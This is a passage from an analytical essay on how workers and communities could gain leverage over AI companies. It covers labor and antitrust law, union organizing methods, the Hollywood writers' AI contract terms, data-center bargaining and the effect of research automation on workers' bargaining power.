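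In the United States, the 30 supervisors would have no protection in any of the first three cases. The other 170 could improve their position by making a real demand about their own working conditions, but adding one as an afterthought would probably fail. The Microsoft memo quotes an appeals court's warning that employees can't gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

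An American employer must also try to accommodate an employee whose religion forbids weapons work, unless doing so would substantially burden the business. This could excuse a few of the 200 engineers, but it would not help a group whose objections are mainly political.

A company that can legally fire 200 engineers for refusing military work may still prefer to give the work to someone else if it needs those engineers for other products. Labor law's protection matters most to people the company could easily do without. OpenAI's staff did not depend on it in 2023, because they could lawfully resign and Microsoft had promised them jobs.

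### Secrecy

Engineers have to talk to each other before they can refuse together. American employees may discuss pay and working conditions with each other, even if their contracts forbid it, but they may not publish trade secrets. In a memo released in March 2026, National Labor Relations Board lawyers concluded that an employee lost legal protection by posting a link to an internal meeting about sensitive business information, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*. The company could fire the employee even though the link required a password.

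The agency is also becoming more lenient about contracts that restrict workers after they leave. In June its lawyers recommended dropping charges over six-month confidentiality and non-compete terms (Reed Smith's *NLRB Retreats on Non-Competes*). Non-compete terms could weaken workers' threat to leave for a rival lab, though California does not enforce them. Carey also wants to overturn a 2023 decision that limited secrecy clauses in severance agreements.

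Whistleblower laws protect some workers who report a danger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers certain safety staff at frontier labs who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. In the United Kingdom, a secrecy clause can't stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. But an engineer whose report is protected may still lose the job for refusing to continue the work.

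### When companies slow down together

Companies that agree to slow AI development face a different legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

US antitrust law bans agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. Safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

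The subscribers still have to prove an agreement existed. Several executives can each call for a slowdown without promising one another anything, and companies may generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all. A private pact to limit the size of training runs would be much riskier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

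Employees have more freedom to act together than their employers do. Antitrust law has an exemption for labor, so staff at several labs could strike together over working conditions. Self-employed annotators may not qualify, because the law may treat them as separate businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of private lawyers in Washington, D.C., had violated antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Annotators could face the same accusation if they agreed to turn down work until a contractor paid more.

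### The case for limits

The ban on secondary boycotts, which Congress added in the Taft-Hartley Act, fits Piven's view that dominant groups write rules partly to suppress interdependent power. It prevents unions from using the supply chains that she thinks make workers powerful. The law also gives the most protection to demands about pay, which steers unions toward disputes least likely to change what AI companies build.

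But many of these limits have reasonable purposes. A contractor can do little about a lab's military policy, and the contractor's other workers may lose wages if a strike closes the site. Maintenance duties prevent accidents and waste. A company that pays someone for a full day's work has a fair complaint if they do only half.

There is also a democratic objection to protecting such refusals, which is that they could let 200 unelected engineers block a military contract approved by officials whom voters can remove. A law that protected any refusal based on conscience would also protect engineers who refused to run safety tests because they thought the tests were slowing progress. The best reply is that engineers may know about a danger long before voters or officials do, and fear of dismissal can keep them quiet. This is a strong reason to protect warnings, and perhaps an individual's right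 to decline certain work, but a weaker reason to let a small group decide what a whole company may sell.

Legal limits probably matter more to whether electricians, chip workers and annotators refuse work than to whether leading researchers do. The law is seldom the main reason researchers stay on a project they object to.

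## Organizing and mobilizing: how leverage becomes collective action

Engineers who are hard to replace and free to resign still have to persuade one another to act. The American union organizer Jane McAlevey developed an influential method for doing this. Piven supervised her doctoral research, but the method relies on patiently building organizations, an approach Piven and Cloward distrusted.

### Advocacy, mobilizing and deep organizing

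McAlevey distinguished three ways of seeking change. Advocacy leaves the work to professionals such as lawyers, lobbyists and researchers. Mobilizing brings out many people, but mostly those who already agree. In *Jane McAlevey's organising model*, Brook quotes her complaint that paid staff control what these people do. Deep organizing keeps bringing in people who have never taken part before and may not think of themselves as activists. In a passage on the Agricultural Justice Project's website, McAlevey writes that they help to work out who has power, plan the campaign and win the result.

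A nonprofit that lobbies for safety testing of AI models is doing advocacy. Circulating an open letter among researchers already worried about AI is mobilizing, and the letter can collect hundreds of names in days. Deep organizing would mean winning over the engineers who ignored the letter. They matter in a strike because managers would ask them to do the strikers' work.

### How the method works

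An organizer starts by asking who could grant the demand and what influence workers have over those people. McAlevey called this a power-structure analysis, according to Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed Labor Movement*. The organizer also charts the workforce, recording where people work and whether they support the campaign, to find where support is missing.

The next step is to ask people in each team which colleague they most respect and would most willingly follow. McAlevey called these colleagues "organic leaders". They are seldom the union's keenest supporters, and managers often like them too (Swerdlow, 2021, *What Method of Organizing?*). The organizer talks to each of them alone, finds out what they want to change at work, and asks whether they will put up with it or take a risk to change it.

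Leaders who agree then have to show that their colleagues will follow them. They do this through "structure tests", a series of public actions, each riskier than the last. Workers might sign a petition, then pose for a group photograph, wear a union button and join a lunchtime protest. McAlevey told The Nation that the tests show whether the campaign has won over most of the trusted people. If a leader can't get colleagues to take part, the organizer looks for someone else. Brook reports that she wanted at least 80 percent of workers to join these actions and at least 90 percent to support a strike.

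The Los Angeles teachers' union used this approach before its strike in January 2019. It held pickets and rallies to measure participation, then concentrated on the schools where support was weakest. Portside reports that the teachers won their demands within six days.

Structure tests can also change what management expects. In the earlier pay dispute example, the company could settle for $50 million or spend $8 million waiting to see whether the workers gave up on day 12. Settling before the strike would make sense only if managers thought the workers had more than an 84 percent chance of lasting past day 12. A petition alone probably wouldn't convince them of that, but a series of larger and riskier actions might.

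### A lab of 1,000 people

McAlevey used a workplace of this size as an example in the interview *How the Left Builds Power All Wrong* (Socialist Project, 2022). She said an organizer with a list of 1,000 employees has to build at least 90 percent unity.

Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees, all from one research team, sign a letter threatening to stop work unless the company delays a model for more testing. Managers could replace them if only one in nine of the other employees were suitable. They could also offer the team a different project or postpone its work.

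Now suppose 700 people sign, including about 70 percent of every team the lab needs to train and run its models. Only 300 people remain to cover 700 jobs, and many lack the skills. The lab can no longer solve the problem by moving staff between teams, and firing the signers would do as much damage as a strike.

The total can be misleading, however. If most of the 700 work in sales and administration, the lab could probably still train models without them. If the 100 are the only people who can keep the training computers running, they may have more leverage than 700 signers elsewhere.

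Even 700 signatures spread across the critical teams would not meet McAlevey's standard for a strike, because signing a letter is easier than giving up pay. If only half the signers walked out, 650 people would stay at work. An organizer would want a harder test first, such as a lunchtime protest. If 650 of the signers came, managers would have good reason to believe the threat, but if 150 came, they would probably wait. Google DeepMind's organizers hope for a ballot turnout of more than half, which is a much lower standard.

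### Does a large majority win strikes?

McAlevey's own cases can't show how often her method works, because she focused on campaigns that succeeded. Only three of the 12 she studied for her doctorate used strikes. Swerdlow, a retired teacher and union activist, describes a hospital campaign in which McAlevey's union signed up 70 percent of the workers in 2006 but barely survived two votes to remove it in 2008. Swerdlow blames McAlevey's decision to replace the workers' grievance procedure with a joint committee of workers and managers. The method may be better at building a majority than at keeping one. Samsung's largest union similarly struggled to keep its majority, losing it soon after winning bonuses that divided its members.

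Larger studies give a better idea of how participation affects strikes, though the best data are very old. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) analyzed 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Workers won at least some of their demands in 53 percent of them. The study accounted for differences such as industry, strike length and pay.

| Feature of the strike | Change in the chance of success |
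|---|---|
| Less than 98 percent of the workforce took part | Down about 8 percentage points |
| Less than half of the workforce took part | Down about 11 points |
| A union backed the strike | Up about 14 points |
| The employer hired replacements | Down about 33 points |

These results support McAlevey's view that participation matters, but they don't support a sharp threshold at 90 percent. Replacement workers mattered much more than participation. Some employers may have hired them because a strike already looked weak, so the figure could overstate their effect. Even so, the results suggest that a group should worry at least as much about who could replace its members as about how many of them will walk out.

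Unions may have helped more than the table suggests, because workers with a union's support were willing to take on tougher employers. Bittarello (2019), in *Essays on Labor History*, used the locations of branches of the Knights of Labor, a mass union of the time, to isolate the effect of organization. He estimates that a union raised the chance of success by 32 percentage points, from 38 percent, and reduced the chance that strikers lost their jobs by 22 points, from 56 percent. But he found no sign that unions won larger concessions. This is good evidence that organization helps workers win ordinary demands, but weaker evidence that it could win something as costly as a halt to AI development.

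Small groups also have some advantages. In *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*, Card and Olson (1992) found that workers in the 1880s had more bargaining power in disputes involving fewer people. A century later, unions won 49 percent of elections among groups of fewer than 100 workers but only 24 percent among groups of 200–500, according to a report by the labor researcher Kate Bronfenbrenner. A lab of 1,000 people would therefore be difficult to organize.

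The same elections give McAlevey's approach some support. *The Role of Union Strategies in NLRB Certification Elections* (Bronfenbrenner, 1997) studied 261 campaigns and found that the union's tactics explained more of the difference in results than the employer's tactics or the type of workforce. Unions did better when they relied on personal contact and heavily involved ordinary workers. However, they may also have put more effort into the campaigns they expected to win.

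### What tech organizers report

Some of McAlevey's steps are harder to carry out in tech companies. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American organizers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, support staff and contractors. Several said that tech workers focus too much on software and too little on relationships. One engineer said that unions are built mainly through one-to-one conversations, and that software jobs don't teach people how to have them.

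Secrecy also made organizing harder. Organizers used private messaging apps because their employers could monitor company systems, but complicated security rules put off less technical colleagues and made some people feel distrusted. By contrast, one worker became more comfortable backing the union after seeing colleagues do so on the company's chat system. Structure tests should work in roughly this way, though visible support also lets managers see whom to watch.

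Employers had several ways to break up a campaign. One company shut down its internal chat system for several weeks after a worker got involved in a union drive. Another offered every employee money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. A rich AI lab could make a similar offer to the most influential engineers in a campaign, although it would lose their skills. Layoffs led some workers to organize but frightened others, especially those whose visas depended on their jobs.

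Some campaigns won higher pay, better health insurance and limits on monitoring. The study can't show how common such victories are, because Sum and colleagues recruited partly through an organizers' network and a labor conference. Three of the four researchers had also been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviews are more useful for understanding why campaigns stall than for predicting whether one at a frontier lab would succeed.

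### The Alphabet Workers Union

The Alphabet Workers Union has tried to gain influence at Google without first winning a majority. It is open to employees and contractors in the United States and Canada, and members pay 1 percent of their earnings in dues. The union began in January 2021 with just over 200 members, according to Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*. It now has more than a thousand, according to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Alphabet has more than 190,000 employees, not counting contractors.

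Without a majority, the union can't require Google to bargain over employees' pay and conditions. It can still organize smaller groups, and most of its clearest successes involve contractors:

- Data center workers recovered a canceled $200 weekly bonus within two days of organizing, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Our Wins*.
- Google Maps contractors threatened to strike over a return to the office and won a 90-day delay.
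- The search raters' raise of 2023 reached between 3,000 and 5,000 people and was worth about $10 million in all, by the union's estimate in CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*.
- Writers and designers employed by Accenture won a contract after 11 months of bargaining. It makes the company consider their views on software tools, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024).

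These demands were cheap to meet for companies as large as Google and its contractors. The gains could also be short-lived. Contract workers who managed music for YouTube voted 41–0 for the union in 2023, but lost their jobs less than a year later when Google let their employer's contract expire.

The union's campaign for job security is a better test of its support among Google employees. The union wants guaranteed severance pay, voluntary buyouts before compulsory layoffs, the option to take severance as paid leave, and an end to quotas in performance ratings. CWA, the union's parent organization, reports that by late April 2026 more than 3,800 people had signed the petition and hundreds had appeared in a public photo collage. By July 16 the petition had 4,500 signatures, and more than 100 employees rallied at Google's headquarters to deliver it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500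 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

The signers made up about 2.4 percent of Alphabet's workforce, and far fewer people joined the riskier actions. The comparison is rough because the rally was at only one site, but managers had little reason to expect a large strike. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive did not meet the organizers, though they described a productive talk with one of his staff. They gave the company two weeks to answer, and it had not formally replied by July 21, according to 商傳媒's *Google員工連署籲提高裁員透明度 逾4,500人支持改善資遣制度* (2026).

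A minority union can still give people experience they use later. One organizer told Sum and colleagues that the 2018 Google walkout, which about 20,000 people joined, inspired workers at other companies to unionize. The walkout also led Google to stop requiring private arbitration of sexual harassment claims a week later.

### When to wait for a majority

Piven and Cloward would object that a group that spends a crisis building a majority may find that the crisis has passed. The labor historian Gerald Friedman similarly finds that workers have usually joined unions in large numbers at moments of great excitement, and rarely one by one. Brook notes that the number of American strikes more than doubled in 1933, two years before the founding of the union federation whose methods McAlevey said she was reviving.

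Brook also criticizes the 90 percent rule because it gives cautious union officials a reason to block strikes that most members want. The socialist site rs21 replies that he blames McAlevey for the way officials misuse her ideas. But she did distrust spontaneous strikes. She thought they might win something at first by surprising an employer, but usually failed once the company brought in specialists to fight the union.

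Two disputes involving American air traffic controllers show that the number of people who withhold cooperation doesn't by itself determine whether they succeed. In August 1981, nearly 13,000 controllers went on strike illegally for much higher pay and a shorter week. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work soon had most flights running.

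In January 2019, air traffic controllers had been working without pay for weeks because of a government shutdown. One Friday, about 10 of them stayed home, which briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. President Trump agreed that afternoon to reopen the government. The controllers' union denied organizing the absences, which were probably only one cause of his decision, since he was already under pressure. But there were few spare staff that day, and reopening the government for three weeks was a much smaller concession for Trump than meeting the 1981 strikers' demands would have been for Reagan.

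| | Quick action by a small group may be enough | A large majority is probably necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Nobody else can do the work soon | Colleagues or new hires can take over |
| Time available | The decision or crisis will pass within days | The dispute will last for months |
| Cost of the demand | The employer can give in cheaply | Giving in costs more than a short stoppage |

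A few engineers who run a lab's training computers might therefore win a two-week delay for safety tests. They would probably fail if they demanded a permanent halt, because the company would have a strong reason to spend months replacing them. Annotators would need a large majority of their coworkers to join them even to win a modest raise. OpenAI's staff organized a large majority within days in 2023 without a union, but many of their managers wanted the same thing.

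Workers can also organize before a crisis so that they can act quickly when it comes. Swerdlow quotes James Matles, a founder of the American electrical workers' union, who said that activists spent four years quietly building small groups in hundreds of workplaces before the surge of the 1930s. The activists could then recruit people who were suddenly ready to join. Staff at an AI lab who already knew and trusted colleagues on other teams would have a similar advantage after a serious accident, when managers might make the important decisions within a week.

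## Whether institutional channels drain or build leverage

Once a group can credibly threaten to withhold cooperation, the other side often offers to talk. It may propose an institutional channel, meaning a recognized procedure for pressing a demand, such as collective bargaining, mediation, a permit hearing or a utility rate case. Piven and Cloward thought organizers often wasted their best chances by turning from disruption to ordinary politics. But most union leaders think withholding cooperation wins few lasting gains unless it ends in a contract.

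### What each side would expect to see

The best argument against institutional channels is that powerful people open them when they have the most to fear, and can then wait for the anger to pass. The sociologist Philip Selznick described a similar process, which he called "cooptation", in a 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. An organization brings possible opponents into its decision-making to head off a threat, and may share responsibility with them without sharing power.

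The best argument for institutional channels is that people who stop work eventually return and then need something that binds their employer. Google's staff won a pledge on AI weapons in 2018, and Alphabet dropped it seven years later without needing anyone's consent. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, calls collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026).

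Both arguments make predictions that can be checked.

| Possible effect | What one would see if it were at work |
|---|---|
| Delay | Talks outlast the crisis, and the offer doesn't improve |
| Narrowing | The group drops demands that the procedure doesn't cover |
| Division | Some members get what they want and stop backing the rest |
| Interest in calm | Leaders soften their criticism or discourage action |
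| Information | The group learns something useful that it couldn't find out alone |
| Legal protection | People join who would otherwise fear for their jobs |
| Money and continuity | The group holds out longer and survives until the next dispute |
| Enforceable result | The other side keeps a promise it would rather break, or pays for breaking it |

### The Hollywood writers' strike

In the spring of 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, asked Hollywood's studios for a contract saying that AI could not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that studios could not train AI on members' work. The studios rejected all of this and instead offered a channel for discussion, annual meetings about new technology, according to *WGA Negotiations* (Writers Guild of America, 2023). *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles*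 (Coyle, 2023) reports that the studios would have preferred to leave AI until the next contract in 2026.

Writers went on strike on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days. The studios had a large stock of finished scripts and unreleased shows, but in July the actors went on strike too, which stopped most of the remaining filming. By day 113 the studios were promising that writers would "not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The guild thought this offer had loopholes and held out for five more weeks.

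Under the final contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material. This protects writers' pay as well as their credits. Otherwise, a studio could have generated a rough draft and paid a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, which is usually lower than the fee for an original script. Studios also have to tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and can't make writers use AI, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. Members approved the contract with 99 percent of the vote (Michigan Public (2023)).

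The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI with scripts was already prohibited, but it did not win a ban. The media executive Barry Diller said the AI terms "protected nothing from no one".

Before the strike, the studios would offer only meetings about AI. The final deal included meetings at least twice a year, but also rules for the guild to discuss at them. This is good evidence that a channel is more useful after a refusal than in place of one. But the actors' strike added to the pressure, and the demands were cheap. In August the guild estimated that everything it was asking for would cost Disney 0.088 percent of its annual revenue and Netflix 0.206 percent (Writers Guild of America's *Negotiations Update* (2023)). Chatbots also wrote poor scripts in 2023, so the studios gave up little by agreeing not to treat them as writers.

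### Enforcing and renegotiating the AI rules

The rules seem to have held so far. The guild met with every major studio and found no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts, according to the union magazine Written By. In March 2026 John August, a co-chair of the guild's negotiating committee, said the protections had "held up" (The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*). But the union has an interest in praising its own contract, and an executive could use a chatbot without telling anyone. Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights*, a guide updated in November 2026, lists court briefs and lobbying on AI but no arbitration over the contract's AI rules. That could mean studios are obeying the rules or that violations are hard to detect. Studios also have their own reason for caution, because US law doesn't give copyright to text without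 a human author.

When the contract came up for renewal in 2026, the guild wanted writers to be paid whenever studios licensed scripts to train AI. Its leaders said they were willing to strike again, but the guild was in a weaker position. Studios were making fewer shows, and annual contributions to the guild's health plan had fallen 9 percent since 2022. The plan was on course to run out of reserves within three years, according to TheWrap's *WGA’s Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage*.

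The Writers Guild and the studios reached a deal in three weeks. The studios agreed to add an estimated $280 million to the health plan, a record, and got a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. They kept the 2023 AI protections but refused to set a payment for AI training. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios saw no need for one because none of them was about to license its work. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, which ended a partnership with Disney. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss payment.

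The studios again offered talks on AI licensing instead of a rule. The notice will give the guild information it might not otherwise get, but the guild can't strike to back up its request for payment until the contract expires in May 2030. Before the contract negotiations, the committee's other co-chair, Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, called longer gaps between contracts "exactly the wrong lesson to take away from 2023". She was probably right about AI, since ChatGPT was less than four years old when the new contract began.

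The writers had limited leverage and used most of it to bargain for health insurance, which many of them needed more urgently than payment for licenses that didn't yet exist. It would therefore be too simple to say that bargaining drained their leverage. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

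The guild also bargains with studios, not with the companies that train AI models. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes letting writers, journalists and researchers appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies directly. Until such negotiations exist, writers are trying other ways to withhold their work. In October 2026 the guild's eastern branch began offering members software that aims to make scripts unreadable to AI models (Phillips, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The software may protect a script on its way to an agent, but not once a studio owns it and decides to license it.

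### The AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft

In December 2023 the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft without having threatened to withhold anything. Microsoft (2023) promised to teach union leaders about AI, bring workers' views to its developers, and work with the federation on policies for training workers. It planned workshops through 2026 and "labor summits" where union members would meet the people building its products. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its employees try to join AFL-CIO unions.

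The AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft could give unions useful information. Researchers interviewed in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* recall that when AI first came up in bargaining, unions understood neither the systems nor how to negotiate over them. But Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* points out that the full terms are not public and don't appear to be binding, so the federation may have no remedy if Microsoft ignores its feedback. Neither partner seems to have named a product that Microsoft changed because of the summits.

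Microsoft's neutrality toward unions has had clearer results, but it came from a different deal. In 2022 Microsoft needed regulators to approve its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, and the Communications Workers of America (CWA) had raised concerns about it. Microsoft agreed not to oppose unions at Activision Blizzard, and the CWA then backed the purchase. Thousands of Microsoft's game workers have joined the union since 2024, according to CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*.

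Winning a contract still took them years. Workers at the game company ZeniMax bargained for more than two years and settled in 2025 only after voting to authorize a strike. Raven Software's workers took three years (NABET-CWA's *CWA Members Ratify Contract at Call of Duty Video Game Studio*). Blizzard's game testers began bargaining in May 2023 and ratified a contract, which includes rules on AI at work, in January 2026 (CWA's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft*, 2026). Neutrality made it safer to join a union, but it didn't make Microsoft settle quickly. Neutrality has also done little for the people who build AI. In 2024 unions had yet to take hold among Microsoft's core engineers, according to GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft*.

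The AFL-CIO's leaders don't seem to have toned down their criticism of AI, as they might have if the partnership had given them an interest in calm. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, has called AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" (Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*). At its convention in June 2026, union leaders called for significant regulation but also wanted union members to build data centers (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026)).

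There is more evidence of division. Tech companies have formed separate partnerships with the construction unions, paying for training and promising work. One boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* describes a dispute between these unions and others that see AI as a threat to jobs. But construction unions wanted data center work anyway, so the partnerships probably deepened an existing split. Samsung is a clearer case of selective gains dividing workers, because its chip and consumer electronics workers belonged to the same union until the bonus deal divided them.

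### Community benefit agreements

Residents who can't stop a data center may still be able to bargain over it. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises money, jobs or limits on things like noise, and the other side usually promises to support the project or stop opposing it. An early model came from Los Angeles in 2001, when the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center needed city approvals quickly. A coalition of local groups won legally enforceable commitments on local hiring and affordable housing.

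These agreements can also weaken opposition. In 2005 the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large project in Brooklyn, signed one with eight groups, some of which it funded. Other groups went on opposing the project but had no say in the agreement. The developer was supposed to hire an independent monitor and never did.

Saline Township in Michigan bargained from a weak position because it had been sued after refusing to rezone land for a data center. Its settlement included about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation, which is less than 0.1 percent of the project's $16 billion value. In return, the township had to drop its refusal to rezone. A town that negotiates before it votes might get more, because the developer still needs its permission.

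Residents can sometimes get a better data center design without promising their support. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect Santiago's groundwater. Google withdrew its design and said a new one would use air cooling, according to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

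A community benefit agreement suits people who would accept a data center on better terms. For people who want less AI development, it may be worse than no agreement, because a developer that no longer faces organized opposition can probably build sooner.

### Intervening in a utility rate case

When a US utility wants to change its prices, the state regulator holds a proceeding much like a trial. Consumer advocates, businesses and environmental groups can apply to intervene. Interveners can demand documents, question witnesses, propose terms and appeal. Ordinary customers can usually only comment. Hiring lawyers and experts is expensive, so California makes utilities reimburse interveners who contribute substantially to a decision.

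Interveners in a regulatory case can win something without threatening to withhold anything, because the regulator can order it. Ohio's official consumer advocate joined a settlement that set minimum payments for AEP Ohio's data center customers, while large technology companies backed a rival proposal. The regulator largely adopted the settlement, which helped protect households from the cost of data centers. But its decision also ended the utility's moratorium on connecting data centers, so the intervention helped them get connected too.

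Rate cases are designed to consider cost and reliability, so an intervener who thinks AI is dangerous has to talk about electricity bills. Marciniak describes a study for Virginia's legislature that found that data centers were paying their full cost of service, but that meeting future demand could add about $14–37 a month to a typical household's costs. An intervener could cite that estimate to demand that data centers pay for new power plants.

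Interveners can lose even when the public is on their side. In December 2025, Georgia's commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new power capacity, mostly for data centers, before the replacements for its two defeated commissioners took office.

Taking part in a rate case doesn't have to stop a group from opposing data centers elsewhere. Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition signed a 2024 settlement on the terms for large new customers of a local utility. It was also campaigning for a statewide moratorium on large data centers.

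### How common AI agreements are

More unions in Europe are talking about AI than have reached agreements on it. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) cites a survey of service-sector unions in 32 countries, published in December 2024. Only 20 percent had a collective agreement that addressed AI, while 42 percent were in some kind of discussion or negotiation about it. Employers may be stalling, or the subject may just have been new. One survey isn't enough to tell which, and the figures don't show how strong the agreements are.

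The agreements vary widely. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr accepted responsibility for its algorithms' decisions, and workers can contest them through the labor dispute system. Ireland's public service unions, by contrast, agreed to cooperate with new technology, including AI. Among French company agreements from 2017 to 2024, 34.7 percent of those that address AI also mention employment, compared with 3.9 percent of all agreements, which suggests that bargaining over AI often concerns jobs. Eurofound describes no agreement that limits what AI developers may build.

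Workers report better effects from AI when their employer has consulted them through a union, according to OECD research cited in ETUC's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*. This may be because employers who consult also treat their staff better in other ways. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* recommends that British law require employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, so that workers would not have to rely on goodwill, as the AFL-CIO does with Microsoft.

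### Does the answer depend on timing?

Many organizers would say that an institutional channel builds a group's leverage if it follows a credible threat, and drains that leverage if it replaces the threat. The table applies this test and shows whether the group could still refuse to cooperate afterward.

| Case | Was there a threat first? | Is the result enforceable? | Could the group still refuse? |
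|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Yes, and a 148-day strike | Yes | Yes, from May 2026 |
| Writers, 2026 | Leaders said they might strike | Yes, but on AI licensing only notice and talks | Not by striking before May 2030 |
| AFL-CIO and Microsoft | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Saline Township | It refused, then was sued | Yes | Not on this project |
| Ohio consumer advocate | No | Yes | It had nothing to withhold |

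The writers' two contracts fit the timing view fairly well, and so does Samsung, which settled the day before a strike was due to start. The Ohio case doesn't fit, because the consumer advocate got an enforceable result without a threat. A channel can apparently work without one if someone in it has the authority to order what the group wants. Someone is much more likely to have that authority when the demand is about electricity bills than when it is about slowing AI development.

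Delay also does less harm to a group that keeps organizing. DeepMind's unions lost about six months to fruitless talks with Google but then applied for a ballot that Google can't veto. They might have lost less time if they had set a deadline for the talks at the start.

These cases are too few to settle the dispute, and they aren't a random sample. A successful negotiation leaves a contract to study, while a campaign that fades during talks may leave no record, so well-documented cases probably make channels look more effective than they are. Groups that can make a credible threat also tend to have more money and members, which would help them in any negotiation. None of these groups used a channel to seek a halt to AI development. If one did, narrowing would probably be a bigger problem than delay, because a labor board or utility regulator has no power to order a halt.

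## How automation changes who is needed

A union can bargain or strike effectively only while the employer needs its members. AI now does part of the work of researchers, chip designers and data annotators, which reduces the leverage of many of them. Others may gain leverage for a time because they do the steps that AI can't yet do.

### Substitution and bottlenecks

In the model of leverage, automation raises substitution because a company can give strikers' work to machines. It can also lengthen the buffer. If a lab's AI agents have already run next month's experiments, the lab can use those results during a strike. Both changes reduce the employer's losses from a stoppage. In the earlier pay dispute, workers had to hold out for 22.5 days if the company could replace 60 percent of their work. They would need 60 days at 90 percent and 110 days at 95 percent.

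Automating some steps makes the others more important. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 for writing code and running experiments and 10 for choosing the experiments and checking the results. If AI cuts the 90 days to 9, the project takes 19 days. If the people who choose experiments and check results then went on strike for 19 days, the lab would lose enough time for a whole project, rather than about a fifth of one.

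This advantage may be brief, because the lab has more to gain from automating the remaining steps and the people who used to write the code can try to learn them. Those who still do these steps keep their leverage only if the steps are hard to learn as well as hard to automate.

### How much research AI can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, they finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code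 to run models for users.

OpenAI counted only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and researchers presumably kept many unsuitable tasks for themselves, so these figures don't mean that agents could do 46 percent of strikers' work. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey that comes closer to measuring substitution. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and compared a smaller team with agents to a full team without them. A lab that already has agents would still lose output if 40 percent of its researchers walked out.

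OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But agents had become good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The engineers on those teams probably have less leverage than they did a year ago, even if nobody has lost a job.

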